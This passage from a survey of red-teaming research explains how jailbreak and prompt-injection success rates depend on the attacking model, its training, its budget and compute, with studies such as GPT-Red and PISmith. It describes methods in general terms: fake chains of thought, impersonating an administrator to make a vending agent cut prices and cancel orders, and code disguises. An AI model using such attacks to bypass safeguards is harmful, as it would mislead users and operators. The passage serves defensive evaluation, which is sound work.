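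Nasr and colleagues say that their figures do not rank the defences. The attacks differed between benchmarks, and the researchers set no limit on cost. They tested twelve defences but left out an important group, CaMeL and similar systems. These make the agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted material, so an injection can't add actions to the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because their search for attacks was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The researchers add that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

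### Replies and later re-evaluations

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept the result. In a 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign*, they write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. They present the model as a first step that keeps nearly all of an agent's usefulness, and point to newer training methods meant to withstand stronger attacks.

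Chen and colleagues had also attacked the model with GCG, which uses the model's weights. GCG succeeded 47% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 98% on the undefended model. The search that reached 96% did not need the weights. The two attacks ran on different test sets, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but an attacker with more access to a model is evidently not always stronger.

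Meta, which released both PromptGuard and Meta SecAlign, published its "Agents Rule of Two" for developers of AI agents later in October 2025. Meta based the rule on the assumption that models can't yet reliably detect and refuse injections, though it wasn't replying directly to Nasr and colleagues. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

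In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ASR of a single defended model depends on the attack. They ran eight attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, using 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising long documents. The table gives the averages. They measured ASR@10 only for the three attacks that train an attacking model.

| Attack on Meta SecAlign 8B | Type | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
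|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Static | 4% | – |
| Combined templates | Static | 7% | – |
| TAP | Search | 11% | – |
| PAIR | Search | 16% | – |
| Strategy | Search | 21% | – |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Trained attacker | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | Trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | Trained attacker | 87% | 100% |

The three trained attackers started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and the same 100 training examples. Standard reinforcement learning did worse than PAIR, which involves no training, so a team that had tried nothing further might have concluded that adaptive attacks hardly affect this model.

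The reason lies in how the standard method, GRPO, learns. It generates a group of K injections and gives each a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes injections with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If every injection in the group fails, every rᵢ equals r̄, every Aᵢ is zero, and the attacker gets no guidance on how to improve. Against a strong defence this happens in most groups. When a rare success does occur, the attacker tends to copy it too closely and stops exploring.

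PISmith rewards variety when successes are rare and the attacker's output is becoming repetitive, and it gives rare successes extra weight. ASR@1 was 9% with only the extra weight and 57% with only the reward for variety.

More varied training examples also strengthened the attack. On AgentDojo, static injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano at most 2% of the time. PISmith reached 24% on one attempt after training on a single group of AgentDojo tasks, and 52% after training on tasks from a second benchmark as well. Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences on Qwen3-4B, and none both resisted PISmith and left the model as useful as before.

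Other re-evaluations found smaller effects. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in early 2025, each with an attack success rate above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was only 11.5 percentage points. Like Nasr and colleagues' search, these adaptive attacks could use outcomes to revise their injections, yet they raised success rates much less, so attacks described as adaptive can differ greatly in strength.

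*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design that makes such differences easier to interpret. Each defence for a web-browsing agent faces two attackers. One doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page. The other knows how the defence works, reads its explanations or the agent's responses, and refines the pages against that defence alone. Neither attacker can change the user's task, the agent or the defence.

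### Defences that held

Some developers now attack their own defences adaptively before publishing. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests ReFuse, a jailbreak detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The developers gave PAIR's attacking model the detector's score after each attempt. The share of goals achieved grew with the number of rounds, reaching 11% after nine, and might have kept growing with more. The developers did not test an attacker who uses the detector's weights.

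A failed attack can also be uninformative. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training defence against prompt injection, ran PISmith's published code on its own models. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero throughout training, so the attacker never learned anything. The paper does not present these runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

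*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested another training defence with an attacker that had more to start from. The defence's developers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker for each target. The attacker's instructions included examples drawn from 16 hand-written injection patterns and, after the first round, its own best attempt so far. They ran the attack on both undefended and defended versions of each model. Success against an undefended version can show that an attacker is competent, but it doesn't rule out the problem that affected RAISED, because an attacker that almost never succeeds against the defended version has almost nothing to learn from.

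Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement have held up in some adaptive tests. One such defence, Progent, checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules and blocks any the rules don't allow. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes and updates the rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) targeted that model with injections that presented the malicious action as a necessary, pre-approved step. On an AgentDojo sample, the average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent against a static injection, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive one.

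The adaptive attack did worse than the static one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the milder wording, meant to influence the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They tried only one attack template, on a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) that ignored every injection in one of the three applications even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Progent's developers found similarly low attack success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own earlier adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

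Narisetty and colleagues expect a fixed check on actions to be harder to beat than a detector, because the attacker must reach the goal through permitted actions or find a flaw in the check. But they warn that most of the evidence for CaMeL and similar systems still comes from static benchmarks. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect ways information can leak from it. A test limited to injections that try to add new actions, like those in the scenarios Nasr and colleagues skipped, would miss such leaks.

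*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine combinations of defences, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding software, which checked each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier here than in most cases because the developer knows which secrets must not appear, whereas a harmful answer or an unauthorised payment can take many forms.

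The newest models resist injections better without any added defence, but their results still depend on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 target calls and 66% at the largest budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker the researchers had. They found it hard to compare their attack with earlier ones because few teams had published runnable code. In their one comparison, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, their attack broke six and an attack from the public Prompt Siren framework broke two, with 25 target calls each.

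## Experiments that vary the attacking model and its instructions

The new attacks on published defences usually used an attacker that was stronger in several ways at once. Other experiments keep the target fixed and change one part of the attacker, such as the model that writes the prompts, its instructions or its training.

### The capability of the attacking model

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measures how attack success depends on the general abilities of the attacking model and the target. The February 2026 version covers over 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, including PAIR and Crescendo, and had up to 25 attempts at each goal. The researchers removed the attacking models' refusals beforehand so that they wouldn't mistake a refusal to write jailbreaks for an inability to write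 them.

Each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, served as the measure of its general capability. An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

A single curve summarises both findings. Exam scores and success rates can't go below 0 or above 1, so the curve uses their logits. The logit of a number x between 0 and 1 is ln(x / (1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the number of wrong answers, is a bigger step than a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The capability gap d is

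d = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and the fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73d − 0.79.

Suppose the attacker scores 0.90 and the target 0.80. Their logits are 2.20 and 1.39, so d is 0.81 and logit(ASR) is 0.61. Converting back with 1 / (1 + e^−0.61) gives an ASR of 65%. The table shows this case and four others.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | d | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
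| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | −1.56 | 3% |

A red team testing the target that scores 0.80 could therefore report 8%, 31% or 65%, depending on which attacking model it used. The target becomes easier to break as better attacking models appear, so a red-team result can go out of date even if the target never changes.

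These percentages are illustrations from a curve fitted to older models, not predictions for current ones. The constants 1.73 and −0.79 also depend on the attack methods, the number of attempts, the requests and the judge. When both models score near the top of the exam, small differences in their scores change the predicted ASR a lot. If attacker and target both score 0.97, the predicted ASR is 31%, but if the attacker gets one more answer in a hundred right and scores 0.98, it is 48%.

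Four of Meta's Llama models did not fit the general pattern, so a target's exam score alone doesn't determine how well it resists attack. The study also compares different models rather than changing only the capability of one model. Models with higher exam scores tend to differ in other ways, such as having newer training data, and some of these differences may also help an attacker.

The kind of knowledge an attacking model has also seems to matter. Panfilov and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the social-science parts of the exam tended to be more successful attackers. They suggest that developers should measure and control how well their models persuade and manipulate people, since these abilities may also make the models better attackers.

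Model size shows a similar but looser pattern. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) ran over 6,000 conversations in which one model tried to jailbreak another. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. The larger the attacker was relative to the target, the more harmful the target's answers tended to be. The correlation with the logarithm of the size ratio was 0.51, so relative size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Harm scores varied more between attackers than between targets.

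Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do, treating them as attackers whose capability stays fixed while targets improve. In the last two rows of the table, an attacker who stays at 0.80 succeeds 10% of the time against a target that scores 0.90 and 3% against one that scores 0.95. On this view, human red teams may stop finding failures in future models, but that would be weak evidence of what a more capable attacker could find.

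The forecast rests on a weak analogy between language models and people. The researchers fitted the curve to language models, and a person's score on a multiple-choice exam may have little to do with their skill at attacking chatbots. People can also share discoveries, practise on one target for weeks and use AI models as assistants, so their skill may change over time.

### Refusals by the attacking model

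Safety training can prevent a model from attacking as well as from being attacked. When an attacking model refuses to write a jailbreak, the attempt fails, and the target gets the credit for it. If the attacker refuses a share q of the time and its other attempts succeed at a rate a, the measured rate for a single attempt is

(1 − q) × a.

If refusals count as failed attacks, an attacking model that refuses 60% of requests to attack and succeeds in half of its attempts produces an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. An evaluator who replaced an old attacking model with a newer, more cautious one could see the ASR fall and wrongly conclude that the target had become safer.

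Extra attempts make up for an attacking model's refusals only if those refusals are random. An attacker that refuses every request about biological weapons, for example, will report no successes on that subject even after 1,000 attempts. It probably refuses the most dangerous requests most consistently, so the results would be least informative about the requests that matter most to a safety evaluator.

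Nathanson and colleagues found that attackers that refused more often tended to cause less harm. The rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This is partly because an attacker that refuses has not attacked. But it also means that a test with an ordinary chatbot as the attacker measures the safety training of both the attacker and the target.

That combined figure can still be useful because it describes what a casual attacker could do with a commercial chatbot's help. It does not apply to an attacker who runs an open model and has removed its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

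### Different instructions for the same model

A published attack usually combines a method with a particular attacking model, and readers may credit the method for results that were due to the model. Russinovich and colleagues ran the automated version of Crescendo with GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo's strong early results were largely due to that choice. A team that repeats the attack with a weaker model may get a much lower attack success rate from the same instructions.

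The reverse experiment keeps the attacking model fixed and changes the strategies available to it. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that chooses attacks from a library of strategies, some from human researchers and the rest proposed by one of the agents. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack success rate was 75% with only the human strategies, 78% with only the agent's and 82% with both.

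The larger library helped only slightly, and the evidence for even this difference is weak. The paper's table gives 82% for the full library but its text gives 86%, a discrepancy as large as the gap between the full library and the agent's strategies alone. Both partial libraries were fairly strong, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would perform without a library.

Knowledge of the defence made a larger difference when Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, but in that case it revealed a specific flaw. Adding another general strategy to a library that already contains many may help much less.

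Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacking model fixed and replaced the judge inside the attack. The attacker also used the judge's scores to pick the most promising prompt at the end. A better judge raised ASR@1, here the success rate when the attacker submits only that prompt, but not ASR@25.

The better judge therefore improved the choice among prompts but did not noticeably improve the prompts. Better selection matters most to an attacker who has only one attempt, such as someone who sends one malicious email. A red team that checks all 25 responses gains little from a better internal judge, although it still needs an accurate judge for the final count.

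Feedback from the target is another part of an attacker's instructions, and OpenAI has measured its value directly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a model with no refusal training try to make a GPT-5-series target break its developer's instructions. They compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacking model could study the target's responses before revising, and allowed the same number of target calls in each case.

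More calls raised the ASR in both arrangements, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of calls, and its lead grew as the number increased. Two red teams that each report "100 attempts" may therefore have tested a target quite differently if only one let the attacker learn from failures. The result comes from one attacking model and one type of task, so the size of the advantage could differ with other models or tasks.

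### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

The main subject of that study is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. It started with the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and targets improve against each other:

1. The training program selects a task, a target and an attack goal, such as sending private data to an outside server.
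2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the item that it may alter, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the target and read the target's responses before it submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The target works on its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
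5. The program adjusts both models' weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as OpenAI had recently spent on the reinforcement-learning stage of its commercial GPT-5 models. GPT-Red's first attacks were crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Its later attacks were more elaborate and included a "fake chain of thought", which is planted text that looks like the target's own reasoning.

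Wallace and colleagues then compared four attackers against GPT-5.1 on the same prompt-injection scenarios, which came from a public contest and had not been used to train GPT-Red.

- The first attacks were those that human contestants had written. They succeeded in 13% of scenarios, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the project.
- GPT-5.5, writing one attack per scenario without testing it, did about as well as the humans.
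- When GPT-5.5 could test and revise its attacks on the target, its success rate rose significantly.
- GPT-Red, which could also test its attacks, did best and succeeded in 84% of scenarios.

Only access to the target changed between the two GPT-5.5 results, while the main change between the second one and GPT-Red's result was the attacker's training. GPT-Red was a descendant of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into its training to preserve its general abilities. A formula based on exam scores would probably predict nearly the same ASR for both models, so general capability alone does not determine how strong an attacker is. The three attackers that Yin and colleagues compared also differed greatly in strength, even though they all started from the same small model.

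GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 even at the same number of target calls, so its lead doesn't come only from testing its drafts on the target more often. If GPT-5.5 declined to write some of the attacks, part of the gap would reflect its safety training rather than a lack of skill.

The comparison with people is less controlled because the contestants and GPT-Red had different tools and amounts of time. During training, GPT-Red also sometimes had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, which few outsiders can see. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not generally better than human red-teamers, since people may find types of attack that it never tries.

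An easy test can hide the difference between two attackers. In another experiment, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the attackers could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red, with its special training, went on to succeed on harder ones.

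An attacker trained against a fixed target became good mainly at breaking that target and did worse on models it hadn't trained against. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. With self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target.

Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried its attacks for each target on the other eight. Many didn't transfer because the attacker had tailored them to particular weaknesses. Replaying old attacks on a new model can therefore produce a low attack success rate even if the same attacker would succeed by probing that model directly.

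GPT-Red can also succeed against a real system without practising on it. OpenAI gave it a description and a realistic simulation of Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tested attacks in the simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The successful attack posed as a message from a trusted administrator. The simulation gave GPT-Red most of the benefit of access to the real agent, so a threat model that limits calls to the real system may still understate what an attacker can learn.

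### Testing a model with the attacker that helped train it

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, and then tested that model with GPT-Red. In scenarios like those of the contest, the attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol, the largest version of the model, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The smaller versions resisted the attacks better than Sol, whereas the curve based on general capability would predict the opposite. However, the differences are small, and all three versions come from the same generation of models.

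The new figure and the earlier 84% measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is more than 20 times safer than GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the model's published safety report, OpenAI defines the newer rate as successful attacks divided by total target calls.

An attacker can have a low success rate per call and still break a high share of scenarios. If every call had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 calls would be about 85% (1 − 0.9623⁵⁰). If all the successes instead came from a few weak scenarios, the share of broken scenarios could stay near 4%. GPT-Red's attempts aren't independent, because it learns from each one, so the true share can't be calculated from the published rate.

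OpenAI used the same measure for several of its own models, starting with GPT-5.3, and the rate fell with each generation. This comparison is sounder, although the earlier models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The test also left out the filters and other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so it probably overstates how often the same attacks would work there.

A bigger difficulty is that GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's attacks. It may have learned to recognise patterns in those attacks while remaining vulnerable to an attacker that uses different ones. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so its training had not adapted it to GPT-5.6.

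Wallace and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by testing GPT-5.6 on material withheld from its training. They trained the model on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which an agent uses tools to work on software. Finally, they replayed human-written attacks.

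| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attacks adapted to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest-like scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Withheld attacks, tasks and areas | Mainly GPT-Red | No | From 11% to nearly 50% succeeded, depending on the test |
| Human attacks from the contest | People | No | None succeeded, after a correction for one scoring error |

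The results suggest an improvement that extends beyond the exact attacks used in training. But attack success rates on the withheld tests were much higher than the headline figure of under 4%. These tests show that GPT-5.6 still had weaknesses, though they deliberately included very strong attacks and so don't represent ordinary use.

The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise them when they failed. Fixed sets of attacks had already proved misleading for the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in the system card that GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, the maximum after rounding, on known injections planted in connected services such as email. GPT-Red still found attacks that worked against it.

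Measured vulnerability to direct attacks can depend heavily on the choice of test. In a direct attack, which OpenAI calls "direct prompt injection", a user tries to override the developer's instructions without any planted document. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with fake chains of thought, Wallace and colleagues found that 95.9% of attacks failed against GPT-5.6, compared with 5.2% against GPT-5.1. The attacks' 4.1% success rate against GPT-5.6 is still about 80 times the 0.05% in the broader test.

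None of these tests used a new attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. The human-written attacks were fixed, and the adaptive ones came from GPT-Red. OpenAI also built the attacker, the target and the scoring system, and TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed. A stronger test would use a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6, or an outside team using methods that weren't used to train the model.

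The self-play experiments suggest that such a test would produce a higher rate. When a target learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped, then recovered as the attacker found another. The low rate for GPT-5.6 could be such a dip, measured before the attacker trained again. OpenAI says that its continued self-play training has already found new attacks that can break existing models, and that further training has made its models more resistant to them.

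## Experiments that vary the number of attempts and the computing spent

An attacker that learns nothing from its failures can still succeed by trying often, and Best-of-N is the plainest example. Hughes and colleagues ran it on eight language models with 159 HarmBench requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had gotten every model to comply with about half or more of the requests. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts.

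Repetition alone doesn't explain these results; the random changes to the prompt also helped. The unaltered request did well for Chouldechova and colleagues, but on an old model at a very high temperature. Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N with the unaltered request on newer models at an ordinary temperature. After 500 attempts, the ASR of Best-of-N was 3.5 to 22 times as high, depending on the target. They also tried a temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Resending the unaltered request then added almost nothing to the ASR on most models, while the ASR of Best-of-N was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at the ordinary temperature.

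### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

In *Fair ASR*, published in August 2026, He and colleagues compared simple methods like this with more elaborate ones at the same number of target calls. They ran eleven attacks on five targets with 200 HarmBench requests and up to 100 calls per request. Three of the attacks were sets of hand-written templates, one was Best-of-N, and in the other seven a language model wrote or revised the prompts. Calls that the target refused counted towards the budget, as did calls that an attack used only for practice. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful.

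The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls they were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP achieved 60.5% of goals within five calls and Best-of-N achieved 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The gap was 34 goals at five calls and nine at 100, so the evidence for TAP's early lead is stronger than the evidence for Best-of-N's later one. But the same reversal appeared in the average over all five targets on a second test set, JailbreakBench. In that average, PAIR ranked last of eight attacks with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

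The choice of attack mattered even more on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives the share of goals that each attack achieved within 100 calls, or by the time it had used all its templates.

| Attack | Source of the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Language model | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 95.5% | 83.5% |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 84.5% | 76.5% |
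| Best-of-N | Random variation | 96.0% | 71.0% |
| PAIR | Language model | 79.5% | 30.5% |
| TAP | Language model | 91.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Language model | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Language model | 78.5% | 15.5% |
| AutoDAN | Language model | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Language model | 96.0% | 0.0% |

After 100 calls per request, a red team that used only Rainbow Teaming could have reported an attack success rate of 0% for gpt-oss-120b, while one that used ReNeLLM could have reported 97%. On JailbreakBench, however, Rainbow Teaming achieved 47% of goals against the same target with the same attacking model.

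Using a small attacking model probably reduced the success of some of the seven attacks that need one. All seven used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far less capable than gpt-oss-120b, and the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted predicts poor results when the attacker is that much weaker than the target. Templates and Best-of-N need no attacking model, so this doesn't affect them. When He and colleagues switched to a Mistral model of the same size, AutoDAN's average ASR on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other six changed by at most 5.1 points.

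The judge may also have favoured some attacks. CodeAttack and CipherChat disguise the request as code or in a cipher, and a safety classifier can mark a response as harmful just because it repeats a harmful request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, avoided such classifiers for this reason. On requests disguised as code, their judge's results and a classifier's differed by up to 40 percentage points, with the classifier's sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The choice of judge made less difference in the one check that *Fair ASR* allows. On JailbreakBench, CodeAttack's eight templates scored 82% against gpt-oss-120b with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and 76% with GPT-4o applying a strict standard.

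### How many poor attempts one good prompt is worth

On Llama 3.1 8B, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of goals with one call per request. PAIR and Best-of-N, which tries scrambled versions of a prompt, both succeeded on fewer goals even after ten calls.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference more directly on three small open models. They sent each of 100 HarmBench requests 100 times in a code disguise and 100 times with Best-of-N's random scrambling. The disguised requests succeeded in about half of all attempts and the scrambled ones in 4% to 17%. Among requests that succeeded at least once, the median number of attempts was 1.5 to 1.8 with the disguise and 11 to 25 with scrambling. Yet after 100 attempts the two attacks had succeeded on similar shares of the requests on two of the three models (95% and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B, for example), so reporting only ASR@100 would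 have made them look nearly equal there.

A good prompt can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues placed a fixed opening text before each request and then applied Best-of-N to the whole prompt. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this reached in 218 attempts the ASR that Best-of-N alone had reached after 6,000. The number of attempts fell by a factor of 40 on GPT-4o, 17 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 85 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without Best-of-N, the opening text achieved only 6.3% of goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

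These reductions exclude the work of finding the opening texts. For the GPT and Gemini models, an attacking model revised candidates for up to 30 rounds. For Claude, the researchers assembled 100 examples of a model complying with harmful requests, using responses from earlier Best-of-N runs. The resulting prompt was also very long, so the target model had to process much more text in each of the 218 attempts.

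How far extra attempts can make up for a weaker prompt depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison with SAGE, a published defence that tells the target to assess each request before answering it. Against SAGE, the attacker needed both the better prompt and repeated attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 100 scrambled attempts succeeded on 3% of requests, and a single attempt with the code disguise succeeded on under 5%. One hundred attempts with the disguise succeeded on 67%, although only about a third of those requests yielded details that someone could act on. On the other two models, scrambling never succeeded, and the repeated disguise succeeded on 22% and 15% of requests.

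The number of poor attempts needed to match one good prompt may also change during an attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding adversarial text to a prompt can change the growth of the success rate from slow and polynomial to exponential. That number would then rise as the budget grew. Biroli thinks the apparent change in growth may come from the limited number of requests in the test set.

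The benefits of better prompts and of more attempts are hard to separate even within one method. PAIR refines its prompts with feedback, but *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success in one test to the number of first drafts it sampled. In that test, the open model Mixtral attacked GPT-3.5. *LIAR* promotes a rival method based on sampling, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, the result is consistent with GPT-Red's larger gains from sequential search if weak attacking models are worse at using feedback than strong ones.

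A prompt that works well on one target may also fail on another. He and colleagues tested several attacks on newer commercial models, with at most 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge. CodeAttack's templates achieved 33% of goals on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers' new attack, ReCode, rewrites the request, scrambles it slightly and wraps it in code. It achieved 85% of goals on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini and 46% on Claude. Without the code wrapping, the result rose to 57% on Claude, possibly because Claude's safeguards detected the wrapping, but fell on the other two models.

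### Counting computation instead of calls

The amount of computation behind each call to the target model varies widely between attacks. At each step, GCG calculates a gradient and tests 128 candidate changes to its string before it generates a single response to be judged, whereas a template attack just fills in the template and sends it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attacks by computation. It takes the idea from computer security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor.

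The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Passing text through a language model takes about

2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 250 tokens thus performs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. Calculating a gradient costs roughly twice as much again.

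Ehghaghi and colleagues plot risk, the share of goals achieved, against the average computation spent per request. They draw each of these risk–compute curves by raising the number of steps allowed from zero to ten, and summarise it by its compute to 50% risk, the computation at which the attack first achieves half of its goals. This value is infinite if the attack never achieves half.

Measuring the compute an attack needs can be more informative than the ASR alone. An example comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On the 8-billion-parameter version with no safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of templates all achieved 100% of goals within ten steps. But GCG needed 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, 6.4 times as much as the 9.2 TFLOPs the templates needed.

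Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that received extra safety training through reinforcement learning. They used 200 HarmBench requests on both models and repeated each test ten times.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL version | Compute to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | Compute to 50% risk, SafeRL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |
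| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |

The safety training appeared to nearly double the model's vulnerability when tested with GCG, reduce it when tested with PAIR, and make little difference when tested with templates. The margins of error are one or two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which PAIR also generates, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training.

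GCG ran for only ten steps in this experiment, whereas Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 in their comparison with Generation Exploitation. A longer search might show that both versions of Qwen3-4B are highly vulnerable, or it might widen the gap between them. Under PAIR, the original model resisted better than the SafeRL version at the lowest levels of computation, but the order reversed as the attack continued.

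Different attacks sometimes led to the same conclusion. After the first stage of Tulu 3's training, in which the model learned from example answers, GCG achieved 31% of goals, PAIR 42% and the templates 50%. After the last stage, the figures were 54%, 79% and 90%. Because the three attacks are very different, these increases are much better evidence that later training weakened the model's resistance than a change in the ASR of one attack would be.

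### What each measure of effort leaves out

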